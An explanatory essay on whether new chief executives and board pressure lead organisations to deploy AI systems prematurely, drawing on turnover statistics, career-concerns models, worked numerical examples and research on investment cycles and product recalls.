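# Leadership turnover and pressure to deploy AI before it is ready

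## What counts as deploying AI before it is ready?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers' questions, screen job applicants and read medical images, and they have withdrawn some of these systems soon after launch. One explanation is pressure from leaders. A new chief executive may want an early, visible success, a board of directors may expect quick progress, or a company may hope to look modern to investors, so the system goes live before anyone has shown that it works. Although easy to believe after a failure, this explanation combines several claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true. It also depends on the meaning of "ready", which people often define only after they know how the launch turned out.

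Most organisations still have such decisions ahead of them. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that the share of firms using AI rose 68% over the year to September 2025. Most adopters are still at an early stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a special Census survey, reports that 57% of them use AI in three or fewer business functions.

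### Deployment, pilots and rollbacks

Deploying an AI system means putting it to real use with customers, staff or the public, beyond a test. A pilot is a limited trial to find out whether the system works before wider use. Which of the two an organisation is running depends on how it uses the system, not on what it calls it. A hospital that tries a system in two wards for three months, with a set date for deciding whether to continue, is running a pilot. A company that sends every customer to its chatbot has deployed it, even if the company calls it a "beta".

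A system is ready only for a particular scale of use. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026), a study of AI projects in a large public school system, distinguishes systems that are not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, and ready for broader deployment. Software that is ready for use in a dozen schools may not be ready for a whole country.

A rollback is the withdrawal, suspension or large reduction of an AI system after deployment, or the reversal of staff cuts that an organisation based on it. Researchers mostly use a related term, abandonment. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) applies it to any decision to stop building or using a system, including before launch. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) uses it only for harmful systems and distinguishes it from repair, in which the owner improves a system and keeps it. The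 two can be hard to tell apart in practice. HireVue, a hiring-software company, removed facial analysis from its screening algorithm but kept selling the rest, and Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh.

An organization deploys AI prematurely when it launches a system at a larger scale than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the system later fails.

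### Readiness at the time of the decision

The result of a launch depends partly on events that nobody in the organisation controls, so it does not show on its own whether the decision to launch was sound. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to score decisions, allows scoring by results only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Neither assumption is safe here, because whether leaders have proper incentives is in dispute, and a new AI system seldom has a long enough record for anyone to learn the probabilities.

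A launch's outcome can mislead about whether the launch was premature, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a working system would gain a company $10 million and a failed one would cost it $40 million. If *p* is the chance of success, launching pays on average only when 10*p* > 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 80%. Suppose also that there are 100 launches, 50 by careful companies whose tests support a 90% chance of success and 50 by hasty companies whose evidence supports only 50%. If every failure ends in a rollback, the careful companies produce 5 rollbacks and the hasty ones 25. Treating every rollback as proof of haste would wrongly condemn the 5 careful launches and miss the 25 hasty ones that succeeded. A rollback does, however, raise the probability that a launch was premature, in this example from one half to five sixths.

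People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its result. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome change their estimate of how likely it was, from outcome bias, in which they change their opinion of the decision itself. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied outcome bias in 1988, and *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated one of their tests. Participants read about a physician's decision to perform a heart bypass. In one version the operation carried an 8% risk of death and succeeded; in the other it carried a 2% risk and the patient died. On a scale from −3 (a very bad decision) to 3 (an excellent one), the first decision scored 1.66 and the second 0.88, although the second carried less risk. Someone judging the decision to release a chatbot that failed is in much the same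 position, but usually has no figure for the risk.

Owners also roll back AI systems for reasons other than poor performance. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of them dropped after deployment. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or privacy played a part in 81 of the 91 cases, and poor performance in a pilot or in full use played a part in only 23, about a quarter. Some of the ethical cases may well be readiness failures too, since an employer who doesn't check a hiring tool for discrimination launches it without evidence. In others, the owner may have dropped a working system because of bad press or cost. Owners' public explanations don't always make the reason clear. When Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca, which critics had faulted over misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of upkeep.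 The database collects reported harms, so it probably overstates the share of ethical disputes and misses systems that their owners retired quietly.

The opposite error, taking a system's continued use as a sign that it was ready, is harder to catch. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described five systems that their organisation pushed ahead with when they thought it should have abandoned them. A count of rollbacks would include none of the five. One practitioner had warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might hallucinate, meaning produce false statements with apparent confidence, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Five cases from volunteers cannot show how common this is, and the practitioners may have been wrong about the systems.

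### What to look for in a case

A fair judgement of a launch means reconstructing what the organisation knew on the day. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the European Union, recommends that they demonstrate readiness through records rather than policy statements alone, and its examples include test results, risk assessments and procedures for human oversight. Where records of this kind have become public, these are the most useful things to find in them:

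- Internal test results from before the launch, ideally next to a pass mark that the organisation had set in advance. A system that missed its own target and went live anyway is about as clear as the evidence gets.
- Error rates in real conditions. Tests on tidy, familiar data flatter a system, and a demonstration to executives is weaker evidence still.
- Warnings from staff. These show what managers could have known. A warning deserves weight for the evidence behind it at the time, not because events later bore it out.
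- Shortened testing, above all when the only reason was a date.
- The lack of a fallback, such as staff who can take over or an older system still in working order. A fallback makes failure cheaper and so lowers the amount of evidence a launch needs. In the example above, cutting the cost of failure from $40 million to $10 million would lower the required chance of success from 80% to 50%.

A model can pass its tests even when the organisation deploying it cannot use it properly. Legara and colleagues describe two projects of this kind. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to identify children who may need a health check. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, then needed more than six further months to gain access to additional schools. It held the system back because the training data covered too narrow a range of pupils. The other project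 analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulty. Before any wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see a child's risk score, a comparison with existing screening, a route for referring children to qualified staff, and a plan for continuing the project through changes of leadership.

Gaps like these can call for different responses. Legara and colleagues treat unresolved doubts about the legality of sharing data as a possible reason to stop, and a shortage of trained operators as a reason to stay with a pilot. Their framework comes from one school system, and they ask for independent replication before anyone adopts it as a general instrument. Here, the two projects serve only as examples of an organisation that has a promising model, waits, and can explain why.

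Outsiders seldom see most of this material. Detailed public evidence tends to come from launches that ended in a lawsuit, an official inquiry or a leak. For many other launches, nobody outside the organisation can say whether the system was ready.

### The chain of claims

The claim that leadership pressure causes premature deployment requires that leadership changes or pressure on an existing leader rises, that deployment then speeds up, and that the system is not ready at launch. Any of these conditions can fail. A new leader may leave the AI plans alone or cancel them. Deployment may speed up because the previous leader had held back a system that passed its tests long before. An unready system may also go live under a chief executive who has held the job for fifteen years. A single case supports the whole claim only if all three conditions hold and there is some reason to think that the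 launch would have come later, or on a smaller scale, without the leadership change or added pressure.

Three drivers could create pressure to deploy AI before it is ready: new leadership, board expectations and signaling. New leadership is the most visible. If succession, the replacement of one top leader by another, has an effect, it should appear in early tenure, meaning the leader's first two years in post. The effect may be stronger for an outside successor, a leader recruited from outside the organisation. Board expectations could add pressure because directors appoint, pay and dismiss the chief executive, and can attach targets and dates to all three decisions. A signal is an action that someone takes partly because of what observers will infer from it. For example, an AI launch may lead investors to infer that a company is keeping up.

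These drivers often work together, since a new leader with an impatient board has good reason to send a signal, but their effects should differ. If newness itself matters, new leaders should launch AI earlier than established leaders in similar companies. If pressure from the board matters, both new and established leaders should launch earlier. If signaling matters, leaders should prefer launches that outsiders can see over equally useful ones in the back office.

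All three drivers work through a gap between what is good for a leader and what is good for the organisation. Economists have formal models of such conflicts of interest. A chief executive usually owns only a small part of the company. If a launch impresses people this year, the leader gains in reputation, pay and job security. If the system causes trouble in its fourth year, customers, staff and shareholders bear most of the harm, and the leader may have moved on. Leaders need not be dishonest for this to happen, because people readily come to believe in projects that are good for them. The gap can also cause delay, since a leader who fears blame more than they value praise may hold back a system that is ready.

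### Leadership turnover in 2025 and 2026

Many companies have recently changed leaders. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), a report by an executive-search firm on an index of about 1,500 American companies, counts 168 new chief executives in 2025, the most since 2010. Those who left that year had served 8.5 years on average, down from 9.2 the year before, and 37% of them had gone within five years. For 84% of the newcomers it was their first job at the head of a whole enterprise. Companies promoted 60% of them from inside and hired 40% from outside. (Zillman (2026), in *The AI era is turning Corporate America into a CEO churn machine*, a widely available *Fortune* article, gives 60% as the outside share, which reverses the report's figures.)

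Chief executive departures also rose globally in 2025. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), from Russell Reynolds Associates, another search firm, records 234 departures across leading stock indices, 16% more than in 2024 and 21% above the eight-year average. The departing chief executives had served 7.1 years on average, and 86% of the new ones were first-timers.

Other counts are less dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *November CEO Turnover Report* (2026), which covers a wider range of American employers, shows 1,883 exits in the first eleven months of 2025. That was 5% fewer than a year earlier, even though exits from public companies reached a record. The technology figures conflict. New appointments in technology, media and telecommunications rose from 18 to 33 in Spencer Stuart's American index, while technology departures fell from 40 to 20 in Russell Reynolds Associates'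 global index. The two firms cover different companies and define the sector differently, so both may be right.

CEO turnover has since fallen. *Global CEO Turnover Index* (O'Kelley and Combe, 2026) reports 101 departures worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 118 and the lowest first-half figure in nine years. In the United States, *June CEO exits ease to 138* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) reports a 26% fall over the same period.

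Turnover at large public companies and the use of AI both rose in 2025, but that is very weak evidence that one caused the other. AI may have contributed to turnover, since Spencer Stuart reports that boards and investors lost patience with chiefs who were slow to adapt to it. Something else may also drive both. Russell Reynolds Associates blames activist investors and economic and political volatility for much of the turnover, and a company in trouble may well replace its leader and try AI for the same reason. The fall in turnover during 2026 does not refute the claim either, because the claim is about what new leaders do, not how many there are.

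Spencer Stuart counted 157 chief executive appointments in 2024 and 168 in 2025, for a total of 325, so at most about 22% of these companies had a chief executive in early tenure at the end of 2025. If failed AI launches were spread evenly across companies, roughly one in five would happen under a new leader by coincidence. A few striking failures would therefore occur soon after a succession even if leadership turnover had no effect. To show an effect, researchers would need to find a share clearly higher than one in five, or compare companies that changed leaders with similar companies that did not.

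## Why might a new leader gain from launching early?

A chief executive's pay, next contract and next job depend on how others judge their ability. Economists call the incentive to improve that judgment "career concerns". It should be strongest while a leader's ability is still uncertain, as it is for the many new chief executives who have never run a whole enterprise. It is less clear that career concerns push a leader to launch an AI system too soon, because the standard models include reasons for both caution and haste. Much depends on whether observers give credit for a launch before they find out how well it worked.

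### How observers judge a new leader

Holmstrom set out the basic model in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). Nobody knows a manager's talent exactly, including the manager. Each year's result is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Observers see only the result and use it to revise their estimate of the manager's talent. Employers pay for expected performance, so a higher estimate means higher pay in later years.

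How far a result moves the estimate depends on precision, which is the inverse of the variance and measures how much information a belief or a result contains. Suppose observers start with a belief of precision h0, and each result has noise of precision h. After *n* results their belief has precision h0 + *n*h, and the next result gets a weight of

h / (h0 + (*n* + 1)h)

in the new estimate. If h0 = h, the first result gets a weight of 1/2 and the fifth a weight of 1/6. For example, if observers rate a new leader's talent at 50 and the first result points to 70, the estimate rises to 60. A surprise of the same size in the fifth year would add only about 3 points.

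The first result loses this advantage over time. After five years, each of the five results has a weight of 1/6, as does the initial belief. An early success is worth more because it raises the leader's standing when there is little other evidence, and it counts for more years.

An early failure changes the estimate as much as an early success. A first result of 30 would cut it from 50 to 40, so a leader with an unproven AI system has as much to lose as to gain from an early test. The model alone therefore does not predict haste. It does predict that managers will work hard early in their careers, which Holmstrom compares to a rat race. Observers expect the extra effort and allow for it, but a manager who made less effort would look less talented than they are. Similarly, if boards came to expect every new chief executive to launch an AI system, launching could earn a leader little credit,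 while not launching could count against them.

Uncertainty about ability drives all of this, and new leaders are not the only ones who face it. In another version of the model talent changes over time, so old results go out of date and even a veteran has reason to impress. If directors doubt that success with older technology is a good guide to success with AI, long-serving chief executives may feel much the same pressure as newcomers. (Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, fixed some mathematical errors in this part of the paper, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.)

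Career concerns can even make a leader too cautious, as Holmstrom shows for risky investments. Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that a leader is talented, and that a launch succeeds 80% of the time under a talented leader and 40% of the time under an untalented one. The overall chance of success is 60%. By Bayes' rule, success raises the leader's reputation from 50% to 67%, and failure lowers it to 25%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average is still 50%. A leader who is indifferent to risk therefore expects no gain in reputation from launching, and one who dislikes risk would rather tell the board that no project was worth funding.

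The size of this effect depends on how rewards rise with reputation. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) uses the reward 2*p* − *p*², where *p* is the probability that observers assign to the leader having high ability. Each gain in reputation is therefore worth a little less than the one before. With that formula, the leader in the example has a reward of 0.75 without launching and an expected reward of 0.71 from launching.

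Holmstrom adds that such managers prefer projects whose failure could be explained by outside causes. A leader might therefore prefer an AI system from a famous supplier, which could be blamed if the system failed. The problem gets worse when a manager knows how promising a project is but cannot prove it. In Holmstrom's simple example, even a manager who is indifferent to risk makes no investments.

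Two other conditions, neither specific to AI, favour risk-taking. Leaders who know that observers underrate them may gamble to prove their worth. Rewards may also rise faster and faster with reputation, so that a leader gains more from a success than they lose from a failure.

Timing probably matters more here. In a review of how managers use investments to build a reputation, Hirshleifer describes one incentive to make short-term indicators look better and another to bring good news forward and delay bad news. An AI launch can serve both. In the first week, everyone can see the launch event and the number of staff with access, but wrong answers to customers and the cost of correcting them may take months to come to light. If the board reviews the leader's performance in between, it gives credit for the launch before seeing its faults, so the leader benefits from launching early. A board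 that withheld credit until it had error rates from real use would remove most of this advantage.

### Looking like a fast learner

A second model gives a more direct reason to act boldly. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who wants to appear quick to learn. The manager at first exaggerates new information and later becomes too reluctant to act on it. This result does not depend on a taste for risk or on the shape of rewards.

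*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) models a manager who decides in each period how much to invest in a project of unknown value. Before each decision, the manager privately receives a noisy estimate of that value, and able managers receive more accurate estimates. Outsiders see the investments and use them to judge the manager's ability.

An invented example shows why boldness can look like ability. Suppose a project's value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The error variance is 1/4 for an able manager's estimates and 4 for a weak manager's. An honest manager should give the first estimate a weight of 1/(1 + error variance), which is 0.8 for the able manager and 0.2 for the weak one. The able manager's opinion then moves with a standard deviation of about 0.89, twice the weak manager's 0.45. Outsiders who see a large first move will suspect that an able manager made it, so every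 manager has a reason to exaggerate.

The pattern reverses with the second estimate. The able manager already has a good idea of the project's value and typically revises the estimate by only 0.30, while the weak manager, who learned little the first time, revises it by 0.37. A large revision now suggests that the first decision rested on poor information, so the manager sticks to the original plan even when new evidence is against it. The manager does this deliberately to protect their reputation, though it can look like the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent.

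For AI, this means that a new leader may turn an encouraging demonstration into a company-wide launch and later resist a rollback. But a leader whose first information about AI is discouraging would exaggerate that too, and cut the budget further than the evidence justifies. The model therefore predicts large early changes in general, not only launches.

It also rests on assumptions that fit AI launches unevenly:

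- Managers know their own ability. In Holmstrom's basic model they do not, and a first-time chief executive may be closer to that case.
- Outsiders can see how much the manager invests. They can see an announcement easily enough, but seldom how much of the company's work the system does.
- Managers care both about the project's returns and about their reputation at the end of each period. A leader with a large, long-term stake in the company would give reputation less weight.
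- The project's true value stays the same, so a change of plan suggests an earlier mistake. AI systems keep improving, which gives a leader a respectable reason to change course and should weaken the urge to cling to an old decision.

Valsecchi also describes a 2007 model by Li in which an able expert's information improves faster than a weak expert's, so an expert who changes a forecast can look more able than one who sticks to it. A board that understood how quickly the evidence on AI changes might respect a leader who postponed a launch after new test results.

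### A worked launch decision

Suppose a company can launch an AI system now with a 0.6 chance of success, or spend 10 on further testing and improvement and then launch with a 0.9 chance. Success is worth 100 and failure costs 150. The figures are invented, and the amounts could be in units of $100,000.

Launching now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0 on average, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 − 10 = 65, so the company should wait.

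Now suppose the leader personally gains or loses a tenth of whatever the company does, through shares and bonuses. The leader gets 0 from launching now and 6.5 from waiting, so waiting is still best for both the leader and the company. The leader will launch early only if the visible launch brings personal credit worth more than 6.5, such as a better chance of keeping the job. That is a lot of credit, since it must be worth more to the leader than a gain of 65 for the company.

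The threshold falls if the leader can escape part of the blame. Suppose the leader bears only a third of that failure cost, 5 instead of 15, because the harm appears after the leader has changed jobs or because a supplier takes the blame. Launching now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 to the leader, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 7.5. Credit above 3.5 now makes the early launch attractive.

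| Who decides | Value of launching now | Value of waiting | Credit needed for an early launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company as a whole | 0 | 65 | Does not apply |
| A leader who bears a tenth of every amount | 0 | 6.5 | More than 6.5 |
| The same leader, bearing only a third of that failure cost | 4 | 7.5 | More than 3.5 |

In this example, the leader gets credit for launching, whether or not the launch succeeds. If observers gave credit only for success, and gave as much for a late success as for an early one, the credit would be no reason to rush, however large it was, because waiting gives a 0.9 chance of earning it and launching now gives 0.6. Credit encourages an early launch only when observers reward the launch itself or give more credit for being early.

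A leader who may not be in post for long needs less credit to prefer an early launch. Suppose the leader would still be in post to see the results of an early launch, but would benefit from a later one only if they had kept the job. With the reduced share of the failure cost, waiting is then worth 8.5 times the chance of still being in post, minus 1 for the cost of waiting. If that chance is below about 59%, the leader prefers to launch now even with no credit. With the full share, the chance would have to be below about 13%. Reducing a leader's share of the failure cost therefore encourages haste more when the job is insecure.

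### Why a new leader might wait

The pressure in the last calculation falls more heavily on a leader close to retirement or dismissal than on a newcomer who expects to serve for an average length of time. The newcomer can test a system for another year and still be in the job long enough to benefit. A new leader with a short probation may feel the pressure too.

New leaders can also blame a predecessor. Observers know that the first year's results partly reflect decisions made before the leader arrived, so those results reveal less about the leader. In Holmstrom's model, this is extra noise. If the first result has only a third of the usual precision, its weight in judging the leader falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A new leader can then survive a poor first year without a high-profile launch. But the same excuse can encourage a new leader to launch an AI project that the predecessor began, because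 the leader can take credit for a success and blame a failure on the inherited design. This is another way for a leader to bear less than a full share of the consequences of failure.

Lack of local knowledge should make a new leader more careful. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers managers who can judge innovations only with random error, in a company where a randomly chosen innovation would do worse than the status quo. These managers should reject any innovation that does not look substantially better than the status quo. Suppose a typical AI project would lose the company 20. A manager who knows the business well might give their own estimate of a project a weight of 1/2 and the typical result the other 1/2, and so should approve the project only if the estimated gain is above 20. A newcomer whose estimate deserves a weight of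 only 1/4 should require an estimated gain above 60. But newcomers may not realise how little they know. They may also hesitate to ask for more time if they think a capable leader would already have the answer.

Rasmusen argues that the more successful a company is, the higher its threshold for accepting an innovation should be. A new leader at a thriving company therefore has less reason to replace a working process with AI than one who takes over a company in trouble.

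Concern for their reputation can also lead managers to keep to familiar methods. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) presents a model in which most managers may avoid innovations that are better than the industry standard. Observers judge managers by comparing them with others, and the comparison is less accurate for a manager who tries something new. While most companies still use human staff to answer customers, managers therefore have a reason to do the same. As AI becomes the standard method, they gain a reason to adopt it, and managers who copy one another can also share the blame for a mistake.

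A good reputation can become a reason to hold back. Lashkery and Lukyanov model an adviser who proposes projects with a warning that the ordinary method may not be enough. The adviser lets one project go ahead and test the warning, then withholds the next after a favourable result. During the gap, practical knowledge of the ordinary method is lost between one team and the next. The next team chooses a safer, more expensive method, which rarely shows whether the adviser was right. Their numerical example proves only that this can happen, and their adviser does not run a company. Still, a leader whose first AI pilot went well might have a similar reason not to risk the resulting reputation on a larger launch.

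Finally, an AI launch may not improve financial results at first. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply large American companies had adopted AI, based on annual reports from 2016 to 2025. Only 11% had integrated it deeply into their business processes in 2025. Profitability followed a "J-curve", falling and then rising as adoption deepened. The comparison does not show that AI caused either change. But if real integration does reduce profits at first, a leader who wants quick credit has a reason to choose a launch that looks impressive over one that changes how the company works.

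### When delay is the costlier mistake

Whether an early launch harms the organisation depends on what the organisation can learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. They model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do serious harm, and some sectors may then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt only when the present gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on how likely the harm is, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the new technology, and how much damage that would do.

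Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous. In one numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and if the technology is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and about 8% after twenty. The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up later, reaching full adoption in about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

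Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too fast. Acemoglu and Lensman apply this to companies and society, but the leader in the worked example has the same incentive on a smaller scale. The 40- and 60-year figures don't show how long a company should test a chatbot, because they depend on assumptions about economy-wide disasters, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions. For a single company too, gradual adoption is worth most when mistakes are large and hard to undo, and when evidence arrives in the meantime.

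In their main model, the evidence arrives with time, however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm is discovered only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If adoption is reversible, faster adoption can then be better even when the immediate expected result is a loss.

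For example, suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if harmful, also causes damage of 30 in each. The probability that it is harmful is 40%. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2. It also shows whether the system is harmful, so the owner can drop a harmful one and keep a safe one. The second period is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, or 5.4 if later benefits count for 10% less. The total is a gain of 3.4, and full adoption remains worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below about 49%. (Gans's printed formula for this limit has a sign error and gives a much higher figure.)

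The argument for speed is weaker if the owner cannot reverse adoption. An owner who already expects a net benefit should start more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. One who expects a net loss may still find limited use worthwhile for the information it provides.

A company can often get that information from a pilot. If a fault affects one conversation in 100, a pilot of 300 conversations has about a 95% chance of including it at least once. A fault that affects one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 conversations for the same chance. Wide deployment is most useful for finding rare faults and effects that appear only when many people use a system. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless at first but changes people's behaviour once it is in general use.

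Delay can also be the worse mistake when the existing process is doing harm or losing money. In the worked launch decision, waiting raises the chance of success by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × (100 + 150) = 75 before subtracting the cost of waiting. If the company could switch a failed system off quickly, so that failure cost only 20, the same improvement would be worth 36. Now suppose waiting costs 50 instead of 10, because each month of delay adds fraud losses that the system might prevent. If failure costs 20, launching now is worth 52 and waiting is worth 38, so the company should launch. If failure costs 150, waiting is still better, because it is worth 25 and launching now is worth 0.

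## Do new leaders change course faster than established ones?

The incentive models allow for both haste and caution. In practice, companies change more after a new chief executive arrives, but new leaders tend to begin by selling and closing parts of the company, and they invest less at first than they do later. Research on how AI adoption changes after a succession has barely begun.

### How much companies change after a succession

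*CEO succession, strategic change, and post-succession performance* (Schepker, Kim and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis that pools 60 samples from 1972 to 2013, covering 13,578 successions. After a succession, companies changed their strategy more and performed worse in the short term. Succession had no significant direct effect on long-term performance.

Long-term performance improved under new leaders promoted from inside the company. Those hired from outside changed strategy more, and the extra change led to lower long-term performance. This fits the idea that newcomers who don't yet know a business act too boldly. Another possible explanation is that companies in decline are more likely to look outside for a leader, and some of them would have done badly under anyone.

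How the previous leader left seems to matter less. In a short summary of the findings, Schepker and colleagues report that planned and forced successions were followed by similar amounts of strategic change. This is a little surprising, because a board that has just dismissed a chief executive presumably wants change. If new leaders mainly carried out the board's wishes, forced successions should bring more of it.

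*How new leaders affect strategic change following a succession event* (Hutzschenreuter, Kleindienst and Greger, 2012), a review of 34 journal articles, defines strategic change as change that alters how a company fits its environment. Selling a division would count, but giving staff an AI assistant probably would not, unless it altered what the company sells or how it competes. Studies of strategic change therefore show how willing new leaders are to make changes in general, not how soon they deploy software.

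The review separates reasons for change that lie within the new leader from those that come from outside. Internally, new leaders have no need to defend old decisions because they did not make them. Externally, a board may have hired the leader to make major changes. The difference matters for AI because a leader who simply has no stake in past decisions might cancel a predecessor's chatbot as readily as launch a new one, whereas a leader with a mandate will carry it out.

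Results also vary by industry and country. In one study from the review, Lant and colleagues (1992) found that among 80 computer and furniture companies, a change of chief executive made a strategic reorientation more likely in the fast-moving computer industry but not in the stable furniture industry. AI may be making many stable industries less stable, in which case older averages could understate the effect today. But Sakano and Lewin (1999) found no link between succession and radical change at Japanese companies, and Boeker (1997) found more strategic change under long-serving chief executives at 67 American semiconductor companies. Wen (2009) found that inside successors were more likely than outsiders to break with the status quo in the year they took over, contrary to the usual pattern.

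The closest parallel in the review to adopting a disputed technology is Kraatz and Moore's (2002) study of 631 American colleges between 1971 and 1985. Colleges were more likely to adopt controversial new programmes under presidents who had recently moved from a college that already had such programmes, or from a college of lower status. By analogy, a chief executive who arrives from a company that relies on AI may bring the practice along. This could speed up a sound launch, because the leader has seen the technology work, but it could also lead to a premature one if the leader assumes that a system will do as well with different data and customers.

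### Cutting first, investing later

Spending figures allow a more exact test than broad measures of strategy. In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) followed 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 listed American companies between 1980 and 2009. They measured each company's annual investment rate as capital expenditure plus acquisitions, divided by the value of its property, plant and equipment at the start of the year. The rate was 6 to 8 percentage points lower in a leader's first three years than in later years.

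The direction of the effect is much more certain than any single description of its size. The median investment rate in the sample is 24%, so a company at that level that invested 6 to 8 percentage points less would be down to between 16% and 18%, a cut of a quarter to a third. Pan and colleagues use this comparison, which makes the effect about as large as a recession's. But a few companies with very high spending raise the mean rate to 72%, and relative to the mean the same gap is only about a tenth.

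New leaders are also more likely to sell or close parts of a company. The chance that a company sold assets or discontinued an operation was 21.2% in the year after a succession and fell to 13.7% by the eighth year. In a separate set of company announcements, the chance of announcing a sale or closure in any given month was about one percentage point higher during a leader's first 24 months, compared with an average of 4%. Announcements of expansions and acquisitions became more common later in a leader's tenure.

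The extra closures were mainly of business units that the previous chief executive had set up and that ranked in the bottom 10% for operating performance. Pan and colleagues' explanation, which resembles Prendergast and Stole's model, is that leaders keep their own bad investments to protect their reputation, while their successors are free to drop them. The tendency was weaker when the new leader had belonged to the old management team, or when the old managers kept a strong presence on the board.

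Companies in trouble replace their leaders more often and have more to sell, so trouble alone might produce this pattern. Pan and colleagues therefore looked separately at successions that followed a death, an illness or a retirement. After these successions, the chance of a sale or closure fell even more steeply, from 27% in the first year to 13% in the eighth. The early dip in investment appeared after all kinds of succession, but it was 12.4 points after a dismissal and 4.3 points after an internal promotion. Dismissals thus mattered more for spending than they did for strategy in the meta-analysis, though Pan and colleagues could identify only 318 of them.

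Pan and colleagues conclude, in the version of their paper published in 2016, that investment increases but declines in quality as a leader gains control of the board. Long-serving leaders have usually appointed more of the directors who oversee them. The stock market also reacts less favourably to acquisitions announced late in a leader's tenure. In a draft from December 2013, Pan and colleagues add that new leaders are especially likely to drop business units that their predecessor started late in their tenure.

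If AI followed the same cycle, new leaders would mostly cut existing projects rather than rush into ambitious ones, and the poorly judged launches would come from well-established leaders whose boards had stopped challenging them. New leaders would also be the most likely to end a failing AI project, so some rollbacks soon after a succession would correct the previous leader's mistakes rather than reflect the new leader's.

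AI may not follow the cycle, though. Much AI spending goes on subscriptions and staff time, which don't appear as capital expenditure or acquisitions, so a new leader can cut investment and still give every customer a chatbot in the first six months. Cost-cutting may even encourage such a launch, since the leader may see AI as the way to reduce staff costs. The data also end in 2009, when buying a new technology more often meant buying equipment.

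New leaders who do invest may follow other companies. *Peer effects in investment* (2023) examines chief executives early in their tenure and reports better later performance at companies whose new leaders followed their peers' investments. It suggests that shared directors or auditors may pass the information along. Copying others can thus be a sensible way to learn, but it works less well when the peers have only just started and nobody knows their results yet, as is the case with many AI projects.

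### Product recalls under new leaders

Product recalls are the closest thing to a rollback that researchers have been able to count over many years. Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, studied 125 listed companies that appointed 307 new chief executives and issued 584 voluntary recalls between 1992 and 2016. The likelihood of a recall was high just after a new leader took over, then declined until the next one arrived. According to an Indiana University press release, *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), the recall rate was 77% higher in roughly the first three years than afterwards.

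Mayo and colleagues attribute the rise in recalls under new chief executives to their ability to blame an embarrassing recall on their predecessor, rather than to new leaders selling products before they are ready. They found an even larger increase when the company had forced the previous leader out, which makes that person easier to blame. The decline later in a leader's tenure was also steeper for recalls that left the company more discretion, which suggests that long-serving leaders avoid some recalls that a newcomer would have issued.

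The timing supports their explanation. A company usually needs months or years to design a product, make it and sell it in large numbers. If haste under new leaders caused the extra recalls, the recall rate should start low and peak only once their own products had reached customers. Instead it is high from the start, when nearly everything on sale dates from the previous leader's time. Haste could still add to the total in the second or third year.

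Fortune (2015) describes research linking large stock-option awards to recalls, most strongly among newer chief executives. The research attributes this link to riskier and less thorough decisions. *CEO turnover after product-harm crises* finds that companies are more likely to replace their chief executive after a recall, so cause and effect can also run the other way. A serious defect may therefore lead to a recall, then a new leader, then further recalls as that leader deals with the rest of the problem.

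The recall research also weakens one possible test for AI, which is whether new leaders account for much more than the 22% or so of rollbacks expected by coincidence. If new leaders' rollback rate were 77% higher simply because they were more willing to withdraw systems they had inherited, they would account for about a third of all rollbacks without having launched any system too early. Researchers studying AI failures therefore need to know who approved the launch as well as who was in charge when the system was withdrawn.

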